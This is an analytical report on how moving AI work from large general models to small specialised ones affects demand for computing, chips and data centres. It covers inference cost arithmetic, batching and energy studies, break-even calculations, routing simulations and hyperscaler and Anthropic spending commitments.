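# Small specialised AI models and the demand for computing, chips and data centres

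## What are small specialised models, and how does AI use become spending on chips and data centres?

A small specialised AI model is a language model of modest size that someone has trained or adapted for one narrow kind of task, such as sorting customer messages or pulling dates and amounts out of invoices. Much commercial AI work runs on large general models, which companies sell for almost any task and run in data centres full of costly chips. Moving some of that work to small models would cut the computing that each task needs, but total demand for chips might not fall, because cheaper tasks attract more use and a good deal of AI computing goes on things that small models do not replace. Whether demand falls matters most to the hyperscalers, the companies that run data centres on the largest scale. *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) gives expected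 capital expenditure of more than $720 billion in 2026 for the four biggest, which are Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, and Meta. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment.

### Tokens, parameters, training and inference

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Its parameters are the numbers that hold what it has learned. To produce each token, a chip combines the text so far with the parameters, doing roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A model's size therefore largely determines how much computing each token needs.

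Many large models store far more parameters than they use for any one token. For each token, the model selects a few blocks of parameters, called the active parameters. The computing needed per token depends on the number of active parameters, while the memory needed depends on the total number, because the chips must hold all of them ready for use. V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, stores 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion for each token.

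Training is the computing that produces or adapts a model. The developer runs a very large body of text through the model in batches, adjusting its parameters after each one to improve its predictions. Inference is the computing that runs the finished model to answer requests. The developer pays for training before the model serves any customers, while the total cost of inference grows with every request. Switching to a small model lowers the inference cost of each request but may require paying for a new training run.

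Researchers define "small" differently. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025), a position paper from the chip company Nvidia's research arm, counts a model as small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers one user fast enough to be practical. In 2025, most models below 10 billion parameters met that definition. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) sets the range at 1 to 12 billion parameters, or up to about 20 billion in some cases. From here on, "small model" means one with up to about 20 billion active parameters, which are the parameters it uses to process each token. This definition reflects how much computing a model needs, which is what matters here, but it includes some models that are too large for an ordinary laptop. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, uses about 5 billion parameters per token but stores about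 117 billion.

Specialisation is separate from size. A general model has to be ready for any request, and the most capable current ones, known as frontier models, have hundreds of billions or even trillions of parameters for that purpose. Many of the jobs around them are much narrower. *Exstill* (2026), a chip-design paper, gives the example of a safety filter that assigns each message one of a fixed set of labels. Another is a step in the work of an agent (a program in which a model works through a task in stages and calls on other software), where the model often only has to issue one command in a fixed format. *Exstill* also lists draft models, which guess the next few tokens of one particular larger model. A small model used this way works alongside the large one without replacing it, since the large model still has to check the guesses.

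Developers usually make a small specialised model in one of three ways. Training from scratch starts with random parameters and uses only text that the developer picks for the purpose. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of the task. Belcak and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning a small model takes only a few hours on a GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, as DeepSeek did when it trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on samples from its large R1 model.

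In practice, companies mix these methods. Belcak and colleagues suggest recording the calls an agent makes to a large model, keeping only the records from tasks that succeeded overall, and fine-tuning a small model on them to take over those calls. Someone still has to train and run the large model first.

### Four moves that press reports run together

A company that wants to spend less on AI can move work to a smaller, specialised, open-weight or simply cheaper model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. These options can overlap but are distinct, though news coverage tends to treat them as a single trend. Virginia Tech's *Thinking small*, a university article on energy use, describes small models as open source, free of token costs, hosted on a local network and open to fine-tuning. Some small models fit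 that whole description, but companies also sell small models whose parameters they keep secret, and a model with no charge per token still needs a machine and electricity.

Open weights cause the most confusion, because a model with open weights can be any size. DeepSeek published both its R1 model, which is as large as V3, and the small models it distilled from R1. A firm that has "moved to DeepSeek" might therefore be running a model on a laptop or on a server full of data-centre chips. *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), an article from the Chinese outlet 机器之心 that draws on the Financial Times, reports on the best-known corporate example, the telecoms company AT&T. It processes about 45 billion tokens a day, runs about 40 per cent of its AI workload on open models and wants to reach 70 per cent within a year. The 40 per cent figure covers open models of any size, so it doesn't show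 how much of the work runs on small ones. Cheaper models can also be closed. The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that business customers were also holding costs down with cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading sellers of closed models.

Price is also a poor guide to computing. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied use and prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They found that open models were about 90 per cent cheaper than closed ones with the same score on a composite of ability tests. Competition probably explains part of that gap. Any firm with enough GPUs can host an open-weight model, and the hosts undercut one another, while the creator of a closed model controls who may sell it and tends to hold its price steady.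 A customer that switches to an open model may therefore reduce its spending by a much larger percentage than its use of computing.

Specialising a model without shrinking it saves little computing. A fine-tuned large model does as much arithmetic per token as before, though it may work with shorter instructions. The large savings come from using a smaller model, and specialisation helps mainly by making that model good enough to use.

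This report is about the move to smaller and to specialised models. Developers of closed models rarely publish their models' sizes, and direct data are scarce, so figures on open-weight and cheaper models are still useful. But those figures are evidence of a move to small models only where the models' sizes are known.

### From one request to a power station

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's chatbot where her parcel is. She pays nothing, but the shop, or the software company that built the chatbot, pays a model developer to process her question. It sends the question with standing instructions and her order record, 3,000 tokens in all, and gets 300 tokens back. At an illustrative $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the exchange costs 1.35 cents. Output costs more per token because the model generates it one token at a time but processes the input in a single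 pass. Demirer and colleagues write that a typical bill also includes "reasoning" tokens, which a model produces while working towards an answer, and stored input reused from call to call, which providers sell at a steep discount. Some buyers go through a marketplace such as OpenRouter, which charges 5.5 per cent on the credits it sells.

The developer spends much of this money on computing. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a useful example because it filed a prospectus in October 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company took in $17.0 billion in the third quarter and spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure. That is about 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. At that average, a little under 0.8 cents of the 1.35 cents goes on computing, including the computing that trains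 future models.

Most of that computing comes from cloud providers, which own data centres and rent out the machines inside. They invest mainly in computing equipment and data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Google as saying that about 65 per cent of its technical investment in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and 35 per cent on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years. The money for servers goes to chip makers such as Nvidia and AMD, or to the manufacturers of chips that Amazon and Google design themselves. Spending on data centres covers land, construction, cooling and electrical equipment. The operator also buys electricity for as long as the machines run.

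A single company sometimes handles several of these steps. Google develops models, designs chips and runs a cloud. Anthropic has begun to bypass the cloud companies for part of its computing supply. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), its partners will secure the property and power and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing from them for $125.2 billion over five years.

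If a small model runs in a cloud data centre, payments pass along the same chain, but each one is smaller. If it runs on the shop's own server or the customer's phone, the shop or the customer has already bought the chip, and the cloud provider receives nothing for that request.

### Who pays per use and who commits in advance

Customers can easily stop most of their spending on AI. Herrera and Kahn report in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Many of their contracts let them cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future business under contract.

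Further up the chain, commitments are much larger and firmer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that by November Anthropic had $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with some running until 2045 and $70.7 billion due within twelve months. According to Sean, Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion of its commitments whether or not it uses the capacity. Cloud companies also make commitments in advance. Fitzgerald quotes a figure of $924 billion for Google's future purchases.

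Some of these contracts are less binding than their headline totals suggest. Under its deal with Microsoft, Anthropic can cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, but that either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

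Developers accept the risk because buying late is expensive. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter and attributed it mainly to computing bought on short-term contracts, which "currently costs significantly more" than its multi-year deals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company must arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will bring. It loses customers to competitors if it arranges too little, and its revenue cannot cover the bills if it arranges too much.

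When the shop moves its parcel questions to a small model, the chips already installed stay in place. The developer immediately loses 1.35 cents of revenue and still owes its minimum payments. The freed chip time either goes to other work or stands idle, in which case utilisation (the share of a chip's capacity that does useful work over time) falls. Capex changes later, when developers and clouds decide how much to order next based on the demand they expect.

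### The four quantities that decide the outcome

Whether total computing rises or falls depends on the computing saved per task, the share of work that moves, the extra use that lower cost brings, and the computing that small models do not affect. A simple sum connects them. Set all AI computing today at 1. Let *u* be the part that small models do not affect, such as the training of new frontier models, and let the remainder, 1 − *u*, answer requests. A share *s* of that remainder moves to small models, which need *k* times less computing for the same task. Because the tasks are now cheaper, people run *g* times as many of them. Then:

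new total = *u* + (1 − *u*) × (1 − *s* + *s* × *g* ÷ *k*)

In an example with invented values, half of all computing is unaffected, 40 per cent of the rest moves to small models, and those models need a tenth of the computing per task. If use stays the same, total computing falls by 18 per cent, to 0.82 of its original level. If use of the moved tasks grows fivefold, the total is 0.90. If it grows tenfold, the saving disappears, and with any more growth total computing rises above its original level, which economists call the Jevons effect.

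In this sum, whether total computing rises or falls depends only on whether use grows by more or less than the saving per task; *u* and *s* determine how far the total moves. In practice, the extra use need not stay on small models. Cheap agents may pass more hard questions to large models, and successful products may persuade developers to train more large models. Either would increase the computing that the sum holds fixed, so the total could rise even if *g* stayed below *k*. The share *s* also has to be a share of computing, whereas companies usually count requests or tokens. A large share of requests can account for a small share of computing if the requests that move are mostly short or were already running on mid-sized models.

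## How much computing does a small model save on the same task?

A language model does about 2 × N arithmetic operations to produce one token, where N is its number of active parameters. A model with 8 billion active parameters therefore does about 16 billion operations per token, and one with 200 billion does about 400 billion, or 25 times as many. This ratio usually overstates the saving. Companies pay for chip time, which does not exactly follow the operation count, and a small model may need more tokens or attempts to finish a task.

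### From arithmetic to chip time

Before a chip can calculate with a parameter, it has to read it from memory. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, starts from the simplest case: a single chip, short inputs and a dense model, which is one that uses all its parameters for every token. The chip time per token is then the larger of two numbers:

reading time = (p × N) ÷ (b × B)

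arithmetic time = (2 × N) ÷ C

Here p is the number of bytes per parameter, B is the number of bytes the chip can read per second, C is the number of operations it can do per second, and b is the batch size, the number of requests it serves at once. Only the reading time depends on the batch size, because the chip reads the parameters once and uses them for every request in the batch.

Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre GPU, can do about 1,000 trillion operations and read 3.3 trillion bytes per second. An 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 billion bytes. Reading the model from memory takes about 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. A chip serving one request therefore spends about 300 times as long reading as calculating. When the chip processes about 300 requests together in a batch, the two times are equal, and adding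 more requests no longer reduces the time per token.

Both times are proportional to N, so in this simple case the saving matches the parameter count if the small and large models run at the same batch size. Often they don't, and batch size strongly affects energy use. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 generative models on H100s and newer Nvidia chips and found that larger batches could cut energy per token by a factor of three to five. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that a server with eight H100s used 6.6 times as much energy per token, on average, when handling one request at a time as when running full. It produced tokens 11 times more slowly but still drew about two-thirds as much power. Even batches of up to eight requests lowered energy per token in all four models that *Understanding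 the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026) covers. Single-request measurements, such as most of those in *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025), therefore describe a personal device better than a busy data centre.

When inputs are long, the chip time a model needs is even less closely tied to N. The model keeps intermediate results in memory for every earlier token in a document or conversation (the key-value cache), and the chip rereads them all for each new token. Each request has its own cache, so batching does not reduce the amount read per request. Erdil's example is Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. With an input of 100,000 tokens, the cache for one request is 36 billion bytes, and once a batch holds more than about seven such requests, the chip spends longer reading caches than parameters.

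The size of the cache depends heavily on the model's design. DeepSeek's V3 stores about 60 kilobytes per token. Erdil's formula gives about 130 kilobytes for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has less than a quarter of V3's active parameters. V3 does extra arithmetic to keep its cache small, but on very long documents the smaller model could still lose much of its advantage. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) puts the cost on a consumer GPU at 3 cents per million tokens with 8,000 tokens of context and 14 cents with 32,000.

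V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few blocks of its parameters at a time. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) credits this design with an 18-fold cut in V3's computing per token. Comparing total parameters therefore overstates how much computing a small model saves. V3 has 84 times as many parameters as an 8-billion-parameter dense model, but it does only 4.6 times as much arithmetic per token.

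The design saves less chip time than arithmetic, however. Different requests in a batch use different blocks, so the chip still reads most of the model. If each token uses one block in 32, Erdil's formula implies that a batch of 32 requests uses about 64 per cent of the blocks and a batch of 100 uses about 96 per cent. Chung and colleagues compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, a dense one with 32 billion parameters and one with 30 billion, of which only 3 billion are active. The second used 3.6 times less energy per token, although it had about 11 times fewer active parameters. A third Qwen 3 model, with 22 billion active parameters out of 235 billion, used more energy than the dense one because it had to run on more chips. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, found that batching substantially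 narrows the gap in energy per token between dense and mixture-of-experts models, so the penalty is worst when traffic is light.

Developers can also store parameters at lower precision, for example in one byte instead of two. This halves the amount of parameter data the chip has to read and lets newer chips calculate faster. In 28 comparisons by Yang and Armour, it cut energy use by about a quarter and left test scores almost unchanged. With small batches it can increase energy use, because converting the numbers adds work. At batch sizes of 8 to 16, Chung and colleagues found that the one-byte version used more energy in all seven of their comparisons, with a median increase of 30 per cent. Large models can use lower precision too, so it adds little to a small model's advantage. It helps a small model most when it lets the model fit on one cheap chip.

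Patil (2026), in *Beyond Per-Token Pricing*, measured the combined result in dollars by running three open-weight models on H100s that cost $6.98 an hour each. The table includes two of the paper's comparisons, along with others. In each row, the first model has more active parameters.

| Models | Ratio of active parameters | Ratio of cost per token | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B | 8.8 | 4.5 | Market price in 2024, cited by Erdil |
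| A dense 70B model and a model with 12B active | 5.8 | 3.4 | Energy, one request at a time, Yang and Armour |
| Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 30B with 3B active | 11 | 3.6 | Energy, most efficient settings, Chung and colleagues |
| Mixtral 8x7B (13B active) and Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 2.8 | Rental cost, full chips, Patil |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 30B with 3B active | 2.7 | 0.9 | Rental cost, full chips, Patil |

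In four of the five rows, having fewer active parameters saves less than the ratio suggests, and in the last row it saves nothing. Mixtral is the exception because it occupied two chips.

No row compares a small model with a frontier model, because outsiders cannot measure closed models directly. For very large models, the gap could be wider than the parameter count implies, because they run across many chips that spend time exchanging data. By Erdil's calculations, Llama 3.1 405B, which has 5.8 times as many parameters as Llama 3 70B, is 4.9 times as expensive per token in one set-up and 12.6 times in another. The factor of 25 between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 200-billion-parameter model is therefore a rough guide to cost per token, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

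### More tokens, failed attempts and idle chips

A small model can lose much of its advantage by generating more text, especially when it reasons at length before answering. Yang and Armour ran 44 model set-ups with and without reasoning. Reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the overall test score by a median of 4.5 points out of 100. Tokens late in a long answer took two to five times as much energy as early ones, because the growing caches left room for fewer requests at once. Across all their tests, energy use tracked the number of tokens generated more closely than the number of active parameters.

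A longer answer can lower the average energy per token while raising the energy for the whole request, as Vellaisamy and colleagues point out. Processing the input takes the same amount of energy however long the answer is, so a longer answer spreads that energy over more tokens.

The parameter count can also understate a small model's saving, if the model is good enough for the task and keeps its answers short. Among set-ups that scored above 80 per cent on a mathematics competition, Yang and Armour found a 33-fold range in energy per correct answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with about 5 billion active parameters, used the least, at 1.5 watt-hours, and GLM-4.7, with 32 billion, used the most, at 50 watt-hours. That gap is much wider than the sixfold gap in active parameters, though part of it comes from differences in hardware.

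Failures limit the saving. If the small model fails a task and the system passes it to a large one, both attempts use computing. When 10 per cent of tasks go on to the large model, total computing cannot fall below 10 per cent of the original, however little the small model uses. The true minimum is probably higher, since hard tasks tend to be longer. The system also has to detect failures, which may need more computing.

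A specialised model may also receive too few requests to use a chip fully, whereas a general model pools requests from many customers and many kinds of work. Patil measured how traffic affects the cost of running Llama 3.1 8B on a single H100. The cost per million output tokens was $0.31 at full capacity, $0.79 at ten requests a second and $7.60 at one request a second. The Qwen model with 3 billion active parameters also cost about $7.60 at one request a second, because the operator pays for the whole chip whichever model runs on it. With traffic that light, a smaller model saves money only if it can run on a cheaper chip.

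Patil's absolute figures are somewhat high, because they use list prices for rented chips and leave out common optimisations such as reusing repeated input, but they still give a sense of scale. Keeping that H100 at a third of its capacity would take about eight requests a second, or 700,000 a day, and few firms have one narrow task with that much traffic. An operator can avoid leaving a chip underused by putting several specialised models on it, saving up work to run in bulk, or using a hosting company that pools many customers.

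### A worked example

These effects combine in one formula. Let the computing that the large model needs for a task be 1. Then:

computing with the small model = r × t ÷ v + e

Here r is the amount of calculation the small model does per token, t is the number of tokens it uses and v is the utilisation of its chips, all relative to the large model, and e is the share of tasks the small model passes on. Computing means chip capacity occupied, whether or not the chip is busy, because someone has to buy it either way.

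As an illustration, a model with 8 billion active parameters replaces one with 200 billion, so *r* is 0.04. The small model uses twice as many tokens, which doubles the figure to 0.08, and its chips have a third of the utilisation, which triples it to 0.24. It passes 10 per cent of tasks to the large model, which adds 0.10. The total is 0.34, a saving of about 3 times, compared with 25 times from the parameter count alone. In the sum that connects the four quantities, *k* would be about 3.

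| Case | r | t | v | e | Total | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count alone | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 25 times |
| Main example | 0.04 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 2.9 times |
| Bulk job that suits the small model | 0.04 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 17 times |
| Cost per token falls only half as far | 0.08 | 2 | 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 1.7 times |
| Light traffic | 0.04 | 2 | 1/10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.1 times |

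In the main example, idle time reduces the saving most. If the small model's chips were as busy as the large model's, the saving would rise from 2.9 to 5.6 times. Halving the size of the 8-billion-parameter model would raise it only to 4.5 times, even if the smaller model did the job equally well. If the small model's chips were less than about 9 per cent as busy as the large model's, the small model would occupy more chip capacity than the large one did.

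The article from Virginia Tech puts the saving in computing and energy at 10 to 100 times, and links it to small models' lower parameter counts and ability to run on a single GPU. It names no large model as the baseline and gives no measurement. The range is plausible for operations per token, since a model with 8 billion parameters does a tenth of the arithmetic of one with 80 billion and a hundredth of that of one with 800 billion. It is much harder to reach for finished tasks, because the small model passes some of them on to a large model. Even if the small model used no computing, it could pass on no more than 10 per cent of tasks for a tenfold saving, and no more than 1 per cent for a hundredfold saving.

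Price savings on complete tasks also fall short of the range. *D-Skill* (2026) describes a method that turns a stronger model's experience into written instructions for a cheaper one, without retraining. With these instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cost 8.3 times less per task than the stronger model on spreadsheet work and 5.7 times less on simulated household chores, and closed 83 and 95 per cent of the performance gap, respectively. However, these are list prices, which also depend on market power. Du cites the launch of DeepSeek's R1 at 96 per cent below the price of OpenAI's o1, a rival reasoning model.

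The lower end of Virginia Tech's range looks achievable if a small model can do almost all the work alone and its chips are kept busy. The upper end would also require an exceptionally large model as the baseline. Some of the saving might have been possible without switching to a smaller model. Most of the set-ups that Yang and Armour compared used more energy than another set-up that scored at least as well, typically 2.6 to 4.8 times as much.

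### When a specialised model pays for itself

Making a specialised model costs money before it saves any. Let F be the one-off cost, *c*<sub>L</sub> the cost of a request on the large model, and *c*<sub>S</sub> the average cost with the small model, including the requests it passes on. The model has paid for itself after this many requests:

break-even requests = F ÷ (*c*<sub>L</sub> − *c*<sub>S</sub>)

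*Inference-Time Distillation* (2025) uses the same formula for a cheap model that learns from a stronger model's demonstrations and sends some work back to the stronger model. In that paper, F is the cost of collecting the demonstrations. In other projects, F also includes data preparation, training, evaluation and staff time, so published figures vary greatly.

At the low end, the instructions in *D-Skill* cost $3.28 to produce for the spreadsheet tasks and $1.51 for the household ones. At the list prices above, the savings would cover those costs after about 130 spreadsheet tasks or 16 household tasks. Fine-tuning can be nearly as cheap. In *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction*, Mansuri, Mehta and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to label 2,000 head-scan reports, then trained a 12-billion-parameter model to identify types of brain bleed.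 On 100 test reports, the small model scored 0.845 and GPT-4o 0.850, where 1 is perfect. Labelling and training cost about $6, and the break-even volume was about 900 reports a year.

That $6 covers very little of what a hospital would spend. It excludes the work of the radiologists who labelled the reports used to check and test the model. It also excludes failed experiments, such as this project's models trained on reports invented by GPT-4o, which did no better than the original model without fine-tuning. The running cost assumes that the hospital pays only for the chip time it uses, which would be 12 minutes a year for 900 reports at the assumed speed of 4,500 an hour.

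*Confucius3-Math* (2025), which describes a mathematics model for Chinese schoolchildren, reports that training took 13,109 GPU-hours and cost about $26,000. Its developers used no teacher model, partly because they estimated that training on R1's live outputs would need at least one extra server just to run R1. Reusing a teacher's outputs spreads the computing needed to produce them across several student models. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) shows that the smallest students need the most reuse before distillation takes less energy than ordinary fine-tuning.

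The break-even point also depends on how cheap or efficient the alternative is. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares a fine-tuned local model with a closed model that charges per decision. It concludes that the price per call barely affects the choice until volume reaches tens of millions of decisions, because the local model needs labels, which cost money, and the closed model doesn't. Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect for carbon emissions in *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?* They distilled tiny translation models and included the emissions from training the teacher in the students' total. With batched requests, the students had to produce between 285 million and 3.75 billion tokens before their total emissions fell below those of using the teacher. Batching made the teacher more efficient too, so the student saved less per token.

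For firms that buy their own hardware, the saving depends largely on how heavily they use it. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) finds that a $2,000 consumer GPU running Magistral Small, a model slightly above the 20-billion-parameter limit for a small model, pays for itself in 0.4 to 3 months compared with using leading commercial models. Patil objects that the calculation assumes the chip is fully busy during working hours. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, which allows for lower volumes, gives one case where the same type of GPU takes about 24 years to pay for itself at a million tokens a day.

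The online shop with the parcel chatbot pays 1.35 cents for each request to the large model. Suppose a specialised model costs $50,000 to make, including staff time, and the shop's bill falls to 34% of its former level, as in the worked example. The shop then saves 0.89 cents per request and breaks even after 5.6 million requests. If it has to spend another $25,000 a year on retraining and testing because of new products and policies, it needs a further 2.8 million requests each year to cover that.

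Those figures assume that the shop pays only for its share of a chip. If it rents a whole H100 at Patil's price, it pays about $61,000 a year regardless of traffic. The shop still pays for the large model to answer a tenth of the requests, so it saves 1.2 cents per request before rent. It needs about 9 million requests in the first year, or 25,000 a day, to cover the rent and the $50,000. In Patil's tests the same chip could answer about two million short requests a day, so the shop's chip would be busy only a few per cent of the time, below the 9 per cent at which the saving in chip capacity disappears. The large model's price covered the developer's other costs and profit as well as computing, so the shop could cut its bill while tying up more chip capacity than before.

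## Which work can small models take over, and how much has moved?

In the calculation that connects the four quantities, *s* is the share of request-answering computing that moves to small models. The work that small models can do well enough sets an upper limit on *s*. Buyers may move far less than that, and they can cut their bills in other ways, such as switching to a cheaper large model.

### A million questions

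In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon and colleagues at Stanford University and the cloud company Together AI tried to measure how much work small models could take over at most. They put about a million questions, with no follow-ups, to more than 20 small models. Half of the questions came from WildChat, a collection of real prompts sent to ChatGPT. Almost all the others came from NaturalReasoning, a set of questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and other fields. The remaining 38,500 came from two multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and the graduate-level SuperGPQA.

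The three academic sets come with correct answers. For chat prompts, which usually have no single correct answer, a judge model compared the small model's reply with one from Qwen 3 235B, a large open-weight model. The researchers counted a win or a tie for the small model as a success.

The best single small model of 2023, Mixtral 8x7B, scored 23.2 per cent. The best of 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 48.7 per cent, and the best of 2025, gpt-oss-120b, scored 71.3 per cent. An ideal choice of small model for each question gave a score of 88.7 per cent.

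No real system could reach 88.7 per cent, because it would have to know in advance which model will be right. Having many models to choose from also raises the figure. On NaturalReasoning, an ideal choice among the small models scored 88.3 per cent, while an ideal choice among three frontier models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) scored 82.9 per cent. The researchers attribute this gap to there being more than 20 small models to choose from and only three frontier models.

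The 71.3 per cent combines results from chat prompts and three benchmarks, so it isn't a share of real traffic either. The model gpt-oss-120b succeeded on 88.9 per cent of the chat prompts, 64.9 per cent of NaturalReasoning, 80.4 per cent of MMLU-Pro and 51.5 per cent of SuperGPQA. The plain average of those four scores is 71.4 per cent, so the overall figure appears to give SuperGPQA's 26,500 questions the same weight as half a million ChatGPT prompts. Weighted by the number of questions, the score would be about 76 per cent.

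The chat result is the most favourable to small models and the hardest to interpret. GPT-5 scored 82 per cent on the same prompts, 7 points below gpt-oss-120b, although it was about 18 points ahead on NaturalReasoning. The chat test can show that a small model's replies usually satisfy a judge, but it measures differences between strong models poorly. The prompts also differ from the work companies pay for. Nearly half concerned arts, design, entertainment and media, and only 1.4 per cent concerned office and administrative work.

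Small models fall furthest short in technical reasoning. In a breakdown by occupation, at least one small model could answer 98.9 per cent of the chat prompts about architecture and engineering, but only 40.8 per cent of the reasoning questions in that field. These results describe models available in October 2025, and both small and frontier models have improved since.

### The same model on a laptop and in a data centre

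The researchers wanted to know whether personal devices could reduce the load on data centres, so they compared chips as well as models. They measured intelligence per watt, which is the share of correct answers divided by the power the chip draws. The score for the best combination of small model and local chip rose 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

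Data-centre chips were still more efficient than Apple's M4 Max, a chip for high-end laptops and desktops, when they ran the same model. Nvidia's B200 scored 1.4 times as high as the M4 Max on intelligence per watt. The B200 also finished sooner, but that measure is based on power at a given moment and doesn't include how long an answer takes. Per unit of energy, the B200 produced 1.6 to 2.3 times as many correct answers as the M4 Max. Another data-centre chip, SambaNova's SN40L, produced 6.5 to 7.4 times as many as the M4 Max.

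In those comparisons every chip answered one question at a time, which wastes much of a data-centre chip's capacity. When the B200 ran Qwen 3 8B on 64 questions at once, it produced about 12 times as many correct answers per unit of energy as when it answered them one at a time, and roughly 28 times as many as the M4 Max did with the same model. Moving a request from the cloud to a laptop reduces the data centre's load, but it can increase total energy use unless the laptop runs a much smaller model.

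Phones draw little power but are slow. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a compressed 4-billion-parameter model took about 37 seconds per answer and got 38 per cent right. The M4 Max took 3.5 seconds and got 44.5 per cent right.

### What routing could save

Routing sends each request to the cheapest model expected to handle it, so harder requests go to a large model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80.2 million queries. Four small models with 4 to 20 billion parameters ran on M4 Max chips, and Qwen 3 235B ran on Nvidia's H200, a data-centre GPU, in batches of 16. The savings below are relative to sending every query to the large model.

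| Router | Energy | Computing | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses correctly | 80.4% | 77.3% | 73.8% |
| Chooses correctly 80% of the time | 64.3% | 61.8% | 59.0% |
| Chooses correctly 60% of the time | 48.4% | 46.7% | 44.5% |

The researchers consider 80 per cent accuracy realistic, because earlier work reported 70 to 85 per cent on real workloads.

With 80 per cent accuracy, each saving is 80 per cent of what a perfect router would achieve, because the simulation sends every misrouted query to the large model. The only loss from a mistake is then the missed saving. Real routers also make the opposite mistake and leave a hard question with a small model. Either the user gets a worse answer, or the system detects the failure and uses more computing on a second attempt.

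The savings also depend on the mix of queries. A perfect router could leave 80.7 per cent of them with the four small models, the average of 98.4 per cent for chat and 63.0 per cent for reasoning. A workload with more reasoning queries would save less. A busier data centre would also save less, because batches larger than 16 would make the large model more efficient. A larger baseline model would increase the savings, because the one used, Qwen 3 235B, has 22 billion active parameters and is only just too big to count as small. The cost figures use marketplace prices per token, with the smallest model priced at zero, so they leave out the cost of buying the local machines.

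### Most of the questions, a fraction of the computing

Even if small models took over 80 per cent of all requests, the share of computing that moved could be much lower, because requests differ enormously in length.

*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a model marketplace. The average input per request grew from around 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000, mostly because of programming requests, which often had more than 20,000 tokens of input. Programming's share of all tokens rose from about 11 per cent in early 2025 to more than 50 per cent by late that year.

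Agents are another reason for the growth. An agent usually sends the model the whole history of the task at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 50-step task sends 1,000 tokens the first time, 2,000 the second and so on, for a total of 1.275 million. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, used OpenRouter data to track requests in which the model called outside software, a sign of agent use. Their share of tokens rose from negligible in early 2024 to 52.2 per cent in April 2026. OpenRouter carries only about 2 per cent of the world's tokens, and developers probably make up an unusually large share of its users, so agents may account for a smaller share of tokens elsewhere.

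Small models can take over a large share of requests but a much smaller share of tokens, as an invented example shows. Out of 100 requests to the same large model, 90 are chat questions of 1,000 tokens each and 10 are coding steps of 20,000 tokens each. If small models take over 80 of the chat questions, they handle 80 per cent of the requests but only 28 per cent of the tokens (80,000 out of 290,000). If they also cut computing by a factor of 2.9, as in the main worked example for a single task, total computing for requests falls by 18 per cent, compared with 52 per cent if they had taken over 80 per cent of the tokens.

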